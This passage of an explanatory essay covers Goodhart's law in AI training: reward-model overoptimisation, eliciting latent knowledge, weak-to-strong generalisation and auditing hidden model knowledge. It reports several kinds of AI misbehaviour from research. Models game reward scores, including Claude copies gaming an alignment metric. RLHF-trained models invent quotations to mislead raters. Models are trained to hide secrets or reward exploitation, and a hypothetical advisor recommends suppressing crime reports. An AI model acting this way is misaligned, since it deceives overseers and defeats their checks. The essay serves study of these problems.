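Searching more plans widens the gap between score and true value, but the true value of the top-scoring plan keeps rising. With a perfect measure, the best of 1,000 plans is worth 3.24 on average, and the best of a million is worth 4.86. If the measurement error has the same variance as true value (s = 1), the top-scoring plans are worth 2.29 and 3.44, which is 71% of what a perfect measure would give. If the error variance is a hundredth of that (s = 0.01), they are worth 99.5%.

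As Manheim and Garrabrant say, nobody can avoid regressional Goodhart while the measure is inexact. But the loss shrinks towards zero as the measure improves, and a stronger search doesn't make it grow again.

An analyst can also correct for the noise by estimating each plan's true value from its score and from how plans usually turn out. In the survey example, this lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking, since every score shrinks by the same factor. In other cases it leads to better choices. Demski and Garrabrant consider scores that are always 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal odds. A plan that scores 10.7 is then worth either 0.7 or 20.7, and 20.7 is practically impossible when the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 1. A plan that scores −7.5 is almost certainly worth 2.5, so it is the better choice. But the correction is often too hard to compute,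 and it is only trustworthy if the analyst's assumptions allow for the kind of noise actually present.

### Extremal Goodhart

Searching for extreme scores can lead to situations unlike those in which people first saw the measure track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the measure can then fail. People may have fitted a simple formula that works only in the range they observed. Or the relationship between the measure and the goal may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage.

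In an invented example, a police force scores plans with a measure that is exact for nearly all of them, but a rare flaw adds 10 points to a plan's score regardless of its quality. The plans' true values are again normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The table shows the average true value of the plans that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | No flaws | Flaw in one plan in a billion | Flaw in one plan in a million |
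|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 5.17 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 6.16 | 3.06 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 7.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The measure fails once truly excellent plans become rarer than flawed ones. If one plan in a million is flawed, that happens when the force searches about a million plans. Making the flaw a thousand times rarer lets the force search about a thousand times as many plans, but the measure still eventually fails. A smaller search would not warn the force, because in all three columns the plans that score above 3 are equally good.

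Demski and Garrabrant discuss *quantilization*, which limits the damage by restricting the search. The force starts from a set of plans that it trusts on average, ranks them, and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the average error across the set is at most c, the measure overrates the chosen plan by at most c/f on average, since at worst all the error is in the top group. With c at 0.1, choosing from the top 10% risks an average overestimate of at most 1 point, and choosing from the top 1% risks at most 10. A measure with a tenth of the average error allows selection ten times as strict at the same risk. They are wary of the method because nobody has said where the trusted set comes from, and because stricter selection seems to improve results until it suddenly fails.

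### How the tail of the error matters

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly larger values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so an error of eight standard deviations is vastly rarer than one of four. A power law has a heavy tail, so doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor. A very high score usually comes from a good plan with some luck if errors have a light tail, but from one enormous error if they have a heavy tail.

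El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens when errors are independent of the goal and people keep only the top fraction α of options by score. They write ε for the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal.

When both the goal and the error are normally distributed, the harm is mild because the link between score and goal weakens extremely slowly among the top options. If ε is 0.1, which means a correlation of about 0.995 between score and goal, the measure stays informative until people select more strictly than about one option in 5 × 10²¹. If the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal levels off below its maximum by about the average error. Further optimisation then neither helps nor harms, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call *weak* Goodhart.

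*Strong* Goodhart occurs when the errors follow a power law and the goal is limited to between 0 and 1. As the score a plan must reach rises, the goal first improves, then gets worse, and eventually returns to what people would get by choosing at random. A worse plan needs a larger error to reach that score, and under a power law larger errors overshoot by more. So among the plans that pass, the highest-scoring ones tend to be worse.

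In that setting, selection starts to do harm when the selected fraction, α, is roughly equal to ε. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the strictest safe selection is the top 48%. With a correlation of 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the goal is bounded. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal and the error both follow power laws, but the goal has the lighter tail. With an ε of 1/256, harm appeared only when about one option in four million was selected. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure works better as selection gets stricter, because a few options are so good that they stand out despite the errors.

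Better measurement can change the tail of the error distribution or only delay the breakdown, depending on how people improve the measure. Averaging ten independent readings whose errors follow a power law makes large errors rarer, but they still follow the same power law, so the breakdown comes later. Taking the median of several readings can change the tail. If one reading in a thousand is wildly wrong, the median of three is wildly wrong only about three times in a million. This works only if the readings fail independently. If a plan causes the same error in every instrument, combining them doesn't help.

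Developers can also cap the reward so that no error has a large effect on it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out that this can distort the goal. An AI system that receives a capped reward for trading shares has no reason to care about very large gains or losses, which matter most to its owner.

### Tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues asked whether developers can make an imperfect reward safe by keeping a system close to its starting behaviour. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the system's outputs have moved from the original model's.

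If the reward's errors have a heavy tail, the penalty does not guarantee that training will raise true value. Suppose a system answers as it always did, except that one answer in a million exploits an error worth ten million points. Its average reward rises by about 10, yet its behaviour has barely changed and its answers are no more useful. Under a heavy tail, the original model already produces such answers often enough that making them slightly more common adds little to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning that training achieves nothing of value, not that it causes a disaster. If the errors instead have a light tail and are independent of true value, true value rises without limit as developers loosen the penalty.

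Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores two openly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some of them random strings and others from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring texts found one that scored 2.24, compared with a usual score of about 0.33. A system that produced this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, and would have to move further from its original behaviour than if it always gave the best of 60,000 answers. These errors therefore don't look heavy-tailed enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart, although no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

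Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think the error can grow along any dimension the measure leaves unconstrained. The tests on two reward models are some evidence against this pessimism, but they don't settle the question for larger systems.

### Errors that depend on quality

All these results are less reassuring if the error depends on how good an option is. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. Its errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. A strong search still settles on middling options, because middling options with lucky scores are much more common than very good options. The paper says the average true value approaches 0 as the search gets stronger, but the limit should be 1, the top of the middling range in its example, because the better middling options need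 less luck to score highly. With either limit, strengthening the search eventually stops improving the true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has a heavier tail for worse options. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, so an evaluator who checked only those two statistics would find nothing wrong. Yet a strong enough search pushes the expected value of the goal arbitrarily low.

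Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a goal and a measurement error that are jointly normal. If the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal, however the goal and error are correlated. They call this *benign* Goodhart because the goal still rises even as the correlation between score and goal fades among the top options.

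The condition about variation matters. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 4, and the measure tends to underrate good plans and overrate bad ones, with a covariance of −1.5. Each extra point of score then comes with a quarter point less true value on average. If better measurement cut the error's variance below 1, no correlation between goal and error could cause this reversal. So for normal errors, the improvement view is right even when the error isn't independent of the goal.

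In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, errors are heavy-tailed and largest when the goal is lowest, and the goal falls to its minimum. They also find that, at a given score, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. But a given score is also much rarer with a lighter tail. If people instead select the same fraction of options, the expected goal is about the same whatever the tail. In this example the harm comes from the link between large errors and bad options, which thinning the tail doesn't break.

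A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a measure that correlates strongly with a goal could still select a poor option. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The developers' measure underestimates this drift, but across 100,000 candidate algorithms it still has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The algorithm ranked highest by the measure scores 61,099 on it but only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available algorithm scores 56,539 on true satisfaction. A better estimate of the strength of the drift would have removed the error completely, but the developers could not have told from the high correlation that their estimate was wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

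### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart happens when a measure and a goal are correlated, but acting on the measure doesn't change the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several versions, in which people act on something that causes both the measure and the goal, on a step between the two, or on the measure directly. Large interventions can also change the system. A few windmills on a windy site work as expected, but many windmills slow the wind below the speeds measured there.

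For example, after a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die than people without them. Doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this worked. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. They reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

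Counting heartbeats more accurately would not have saved any of the patients who died. The drugs had suppressed extra beats in the patients taking them, so by that measure the treatment was a success. A much larger study of untreated patients would also have misled doctors, because it would have confirmed more precisely that people with fewer extra beats live longer.

A causal model is a diagram or set of equations that describes what influences what. Here it would show heart damage causing both the extra beats and some of the deaths. It would also show the drugs affecting deaths by a route that bypasses the extra beats, since the drugs can provoke dangerous rhythms of their own. The surrogacy condition described by Athey and colleagues rules out such routes. The diagram shows that the argument for the drugs depends on this second route not existing, and that only an experiment on the drugs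 themselves can test whether it does.

So causal failures shrink as knowledge improves, but that knowledge must come from experiments or from sound assumptions about causes. A capable AI system might design better experiments and spot doubtful assumptions, but it would still have to wait for the results. CAST took less than a year of follow-up on average, whereas a trial of the ten-year youth programme would take ten years. An experiment also covers only the actions it tested. A new drug could suppress the same beats but affect the heart in a different way.

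### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. In the first of two situations that Manheim and Garrabrant separate, people respond to an incentive by finding an easier way to raise the number. The familiar example, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

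In the other situation, nobody is paid based on the number. Suppose the police force picks the highest-scoring plan, and its scoring method overrates plans with long technical appendices. A contractor who sells cameras knows this and submits only plans with many cameras and a long appendix. Appendices and cameras may be unrelated across all possible plans, but they go together among the plans the force picks, so it ends up buying cameras.

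A better measure doesn't reliably reduce this kind of failure. In the invented table above, making the flaw a thousand times rarer protected the force from a search a thousand times larger, but it would not protect the force from a contractor who already knew where the flaw was and could submit a flawed plan on the first attempt. Unlike noise, an adversary looks for whatever weakness is left after the measure improves. People also tend to rely more on a measure that seems accurate, which makes gaming it more valuable.

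Better measurement helps when it makes faking a result harder than achieving it. A contractor can easily pad an appendix, but faking the answers of thousands of randomly chosen residents would be much harder. There is a separate dispute about how far raters can keep that advantage as both sides use AI.

Demski and Garrabrant add that adversarial failures are harder to see in advance than the others. An adversary has reason to behave well until testing is over, so a measure can pass every test and fail afterwards. The adversary can also arise from the optimisation itself, because a search through a large enough space of possible AI systems is bound to include some that would manipulate the measure. They say the four failures tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger, regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn against assuming that fixing the early ones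 has solved the problem.

### Experiments with reward models

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in AI come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied what happens to the true goal as a language model optimises harder against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model). The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those judgements to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

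They tried two kinds of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

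- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly it starts to hurt. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula with n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. If β falls to 0.1, the peak is twice as high and comes at d = 5, or the best of about 200 billion answers. That is far beyond the range tested, but it shows how a better measure can greatly postpone the decline without preventing it. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

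Noise alone could never make the gold score fall, so the decline must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart, and the gentler shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart. They expected causal failures to look much like regressional ones. In one of their examples of a causal failure, longer answers may be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to favour length, and the optimised model writes answers that are much too long. They had seen this happen in other experiments.

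Kwa and colleagues found this decline puzzling, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause it. They think the errors probably depend on quality, since answers that exploit a proxy's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

Two common precautions had limited benefits. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that collecting fresh judgements and training a new proxy k times along the way would add βd log k to the final score. Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd, but doubling that gain would take a hundred rounds, and the α term would not improve.

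Gao and colleagues gave two warnings about their results. First, the gold model is itself a stand-in, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. Such a gap appeared in an earlier experiment, where a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. Second, the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that the formulas might break down once models could do so, and advised caution in extrapolating them. Larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones, but the experiments compared only two sizes.

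### What later work adds

Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the true quality of the answers still rises and then falls. The problem remains because the comparisons are a limited sample of what people want. The paper also aims for formulas that include the amount of comparison data, a factor for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law.

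A larger measuring model helps, but the effect of enlarging the model being trained is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence. In training without a reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. But more capable agents given a faulty reward often exploited it more, earning a higher reward while doing worse at the real task. That finding is hard to reconcile with the weak effect of size that Gao and colleagues reported, though the difference may come from the tasks or from the narrow range of sizes they tested.

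*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that evaluators with greater reasoning ability are not necessarily harder to fool. It also reports that over-optimisation persists across training methods and model sizes, and that repeated retraining on fresh feedback slows it, with smaller gains each time. On this evidence, better measures have delayed extremal failure, but nobody has yet shown that they remove it. The experiments provide much less evidence about adversarial failure, which the original study was too early to observe.

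| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | As the measure improves | As optimisation pressure grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The search picks lucky errors | The loss shrinks towards zero | The goal keeps rising, but by less than the score |
| Extremal | The search reaches cases unlike those on which people based the measure | The breakdown comes later, and disappears only if no error can be large | The goal can level off or fall, often without warning |
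| Causal | Acting on the measure does not affect the goal | Experiments help for the actions they test, but more observation alone does not | Large interventions can change the system that people measured |
| Adversarial | Someone exploits the measure for other ends | The failure shrinks only if faking a result costs more than achieving it | The failure tends to appear last, possibly after every test has been passed |

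## Whether what an AI knows can be made part of what it is rewarded for

Gao and colleagues improved their measure by giving the reward model more parameters and more data. But a capable AI system may already contain a better measurement than any reward model could supply, because predicting what will happen in a city, for example, requires tracking much of what is going on there. The improvement view depends partly on such measurements, but developers compute the reward from something else.

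Suppose the police force's advisory system can predict next year's crime figures under any plan. To do this well, it has to track both how many crimes take place and how many of them victims report. The developers reward it for lowering recorded crime.

| Plan | Recorded crimes the system predicts | Actual crimes implied by its internal model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| More patrols | 950 | 2,250 |
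| Make crimes harder to report | 700 | 2,450 |

The reward depends only on the middle column, so the system recommends making crimes harder to report, the one plan under which crime rises. The system has measured the harm accurately, but the measurement doesn't affect its score. A more accurate internal model could make things worse by helping the system find plans that lower the count. To fix this, somebody would have to get the last column out of the system in a form they could trust and base the reward on it.

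*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes why it is hard to reward an AI based on what it knows. *Latent knowledge* is information that a system uses internally but does not reveal in its outputs. Christiano and colleagues don't define "knowledge" formally. As a rough test, they look for a feature of the system's computation that reliably varies with the fact in question and helps the system predict well. They consider only plain questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and set aside borderline cases. A solution would therefore help with facts that are hard to observe, but it would not tell anyone whether a city is worth living in.

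### The guarded vault

In the report's main example, an AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. It works in three steps:

1. A *predictor* takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and developers train a model to predict those judgements.
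3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best judgement.

People can't follow the more complicated sequences. One such sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor's calculations must reflect the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the real one was gone.

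Under the improvement view, people would add cameras, including cameras that watch other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against a sophisticated enough plan and leaves people buying more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would prefer to ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really happening. If the answer were honest, people could reject a plan that involved tampering even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

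### Two reporters with the same score

To ask the question, developers add a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers in ordinary language. They can't train it on hard cases, because nobody knows the right answers. So they train it on easy ones, in which a weak AI system operates the vault and people can see everything that happens, and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

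To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a network of linked variables whose probabilities change as evidence comes in. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a person's might include "the diamond is in the room". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

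- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms. To say whether the diamond is in the room, it checks what the predictor has at each point in the room.
- The *human simulator* ignores most of the predictor's variables. It takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief smashes the display case in full view, both reporters answer that the diamond is gone. If someone swaps the diamond without leaving a visible trace, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. But the training examples include only cases that people can label correctly, so both reporters give the same answers in training and earn the same score. Training depends only on that score, so it may produce either reporter.

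Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 examples and get 100 wrong, an ideal translator matches 9,900 of the labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 because it also predicts the mistakes.

If developers end up with a simulator and base the reward on its answers, the search will still find plans that would fool a person.

### Better-informed labels

One remedy is to get labels from people who know more than the camera shows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then says what happened. Suppose the camera software has many weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observer didn't think of. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer in training, while the translator gives the right one.

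The report's counterexample is a better simulator, which reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts rather than imitating one observer. It therefore checks all hundred weaknesses, catches everything a human operator can think of, and again scores the same as the translator. It fails only when the vault's AI system exploits something no person understands, such as an obscure effect in the camera's transistors.

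People could use AI assistants to learn more, and then plan and label harder cases. This is close to what defenders of the improvement view expect. The report assumes that the assistants are honest and still finds a counterexample. Training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain to people why each protein folds as it does. If so, the predictor will learn things that would take too much computation to explain to people, and the simulator will fail on those. Christiano and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a method that takes little more computation than training the predictor alone. A developer who was willing to use much more might avoid it, so the objection is partly the race view applied to explanations.

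### Why a stronger predictor favours the simulator

Another remedy is to penalise complexity during training, which favours the simpler reporter. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts. If the mapping is simpler than the model, the penalty will favour the honest translator.

The dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones gets longer as the predictor becomes more powerful, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose that describing human reasoning takes 100 units of complexity. If an advisory system represents the world as burglars, locks and streets, the dictionary might take 10 units, and the complexity penalty would select the translator. If the system predicts the city from millions of variables that match no human concept, the dictionary might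 take 1,000 units, and the same penalty would select the simulator. So as the system gets better at modelling the world, the simulator becomes easier to learn relative to the translator, just when people most need honest reports.

A penalty on computation looks more promising. The simulator has to reason its way to a person's conclusion, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. That advantage could grow as the predictor gets larger. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample that the training questions may be easy to reason through. The simulator would then need a fixed amount of computation, and with a large enough predictor the translator would need more. They found this less convincing than their other counterexamples, and left open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions would let the honest translator use less computation than the simulator.

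Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The simulator gives the same answer for two situations that look alike, while the translator can give different answers. But a reporter can also vary its answers by choosing them at random.

These counterexamples show that each method can fail, but not how often a real system would go wrong, because the report rejects a method as soon as anyone finds one plausible case that defeats it. The report considers it plausible that even the simplest method would produce honest answers to hard questions, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%. The question is therefore partly experimental.

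### Weak teachers and strong students

A reporter that learns from human labels is a strong model learning from a weaker teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used models from the GPT-4 family to test whether such a model copies its teacher's mistakes or draws on what it already knows.

They trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, mistakes included. Next they trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their main result is the *performance gap recovered*:

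(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of it.

On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also trained it to be confident in its own predictions. GPT-4 therefore did not copy all of its teacher's errors, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train an AI to report honestly what it knows. But no method worked in every setting, and results were particularly poor on the task closest to supplying a reward signal, which was learning to judge ChatGPT's answers.

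Burns and colleagues had the correct answers throughout and checked against them many times as they refined their methods, though they kept their largest model and about half the language tasks for later tests. Without correct answers, a developer would have no ceiling to compare a student with and couldn't tell whether it had recovered 80% of the gap or none.

They also point out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting human behaviour, including human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have had little ability to predict a small model's mistakes, so training them might produce a human simulator more readily than it produced an imitator in the experiment. Second, the large model had read a great deal of text in which people performed similar tasks well, so its knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring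 out.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the limits come mainly from the weak teacher and the training objective. It advises against training the student for too long, because the student will start to fit the teacher's errors. Developers would ideally decide when to stop by comparing the student's answers with correct ones, but they lack correct answers in the cases that matter.

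A later study with much smaller models, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days improving existing methods. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the copies were optimising a score that they could check against correct answers, and Anthropic reports that they gamed it in ways the researchers had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. Goodhart's law suggests that a method tuned so hard to one score can easily fail elsewhere.

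### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Burns and colleagues gave their student models fixed labels. A system trained by reward also learns which answers its raters accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a system better at being right or at seeming right. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training on a reward model's scores.

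Wen and colleagues used two tasks whose answers they could check. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had already settled the correct answers. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test, about 34 on average. The model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

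They then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
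|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. Raters approved more of them because the models invented convincing quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. The raters put in at least as much effort as before. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

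*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later article in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the experiment's code cut off the stories so early that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the stories. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by sounding correct. When the critics re-ran the setting that used the general reward model, with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaming the reward.

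In a response printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that raters with little time can't check a long document either, and that cutting texts short is common in practice. The critics answered that a careful developer would treat both as bugs and that the original paper had not mentioned them.

The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to hard-to-measure goals in one way, because a reward model that grades answers about a story it has never read is in much the same position as a rater who grades a ten-year crime plan. The critics' run suggests that a reward will favour true answers when the reward model can check them. But when they repeated the run with the newer model and the text still missing, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. So the lack of information stopped the model from learning to answer correctly, but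 it didn't reliably make the model less accurate. The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether those answers would have fooled more people.

Both sides could tell right answers from wrong ones, but the raters in the original study could not. Their approval rose, so a developer who relied only on their ratings would have concluded that training had improved the model.

### Telling a model how good its raters are

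If raters have a known weakness, developers can describe it to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the rater to each training example, then use the model with a description of a better rater than any in training. They hope the model will answer as that better rater would want, which requires it to use what it knows.

Harris and colleagues trained a model on a task where it had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A description of the rater included its "suggestibility", which corresponds to *s*. After training, they described a rater with a suggestibility of zero.

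| Training | Wrong claims that the model accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs for each method, and three of the nine runs with correct descriptions did not stop the model from agreeing with users. Harris and colleagues could see this because they knew the answers to the sums. They might have spotted the failures anyway, since a model that ignores the description gives much the same answers whatever the description is. But a model that responds to the description could still be wrong about what a better rater would want.

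The reward also favoured the truth more often than the set-up suggests. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user earned a higher reward than agreeing. If *s* was spread evenly, that was the case in half of the examples, and the model could tell which half from the description. The result shows that a model can learn when honesty is rewarded and extend the pattern a little further. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the reward favours the wrong answer every time.

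The paper's other experiment comes closer to that. Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 82.0% for the original model, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication, because even-handedness can't be checked against an answer key and the judge came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training articles.

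Developers could also describe police raters to the model, perhaps as people who see only recorded crime, and then ask for the plan that someone who knew about every crime would choose. But this works only for rater weaknesses that the developers have noticed, and it relies on the model to interpret "knew about every crime" as more than "had a bigger survey".

### Planted secrets and confessions

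Another line of research starts with models known to be hiding something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to act on a piece of information and deny having it. One, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then measured how well different techniques helped an auditor guess the secret. The most effective techniques, which need no access to the model's internals, involved writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue, which often revealed the secret.

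In a similar exercise in 2025, four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a version that other researchers can use to test their methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

In both cases the researchers knew the secret because they had planted it. Planting secrets is a good way to compare techniques, and a technique that can't find a planted secret is unlikely to find one that a model picked up by itself. But an auditor of an ordinary system doesn't know whether it has a secret, so a search that finds nothing may mean that there is no secret or that the technique doesn't work on that system. Secrets that a model picks up by itself may also be harder to extract than ones that researchers trained into it over a short period.

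Developers can also train a system to disclose information itself. In *confession training*, the system gives an answer and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions and what shortcuts it took. Developers reward the account only for honesty and don't let it affect the answer's score, so hiding a failure or shortcut earns the system no extra reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality within the model to reveal information the model has. This personality has an advantage over an outside observer because it can draw directly on the model's internal state.

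One argument for confessions is that the truth is often the easiest thing to report, because an invented account has to fit everything else the judge can see. But honest accounts score best only where the grader can check them, as in a programming task with a planted loophole. Elsewhere, an account that merely sounds candid scores as well as a true one. The confession is then another reporter, rewarded equally for translating and simulating.

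Random audits can make lying score worse than honesty in some cases. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* suggests investigating a few answers much more thoroughly than usual and penalising those that would otherwise have fooled people. Suppose a false account gains 1 point when nobody investigates and loses P points when an audit exposes it. If developers audit 1% of accounts, lying lowers the expected score once P is more than 99. Audits of burglary reports could work like this, because a detective with enough time can often find out what happened. But the audit has to be able to uncover the truth, and a system that can tell which lies an audit would miss can keep telling those.

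### Reading answers from a model's internals

Developers might be able to find out what a system knows without its cooperation. A *probe* is a small program that they train to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Split Personality Training* cites several studies in which this worked. In one of them, probes recovered the right answers from "quirky" models even when the models' outputs were wrong. This supports the basic premise of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that a model can represent the truth internally while its output is false.

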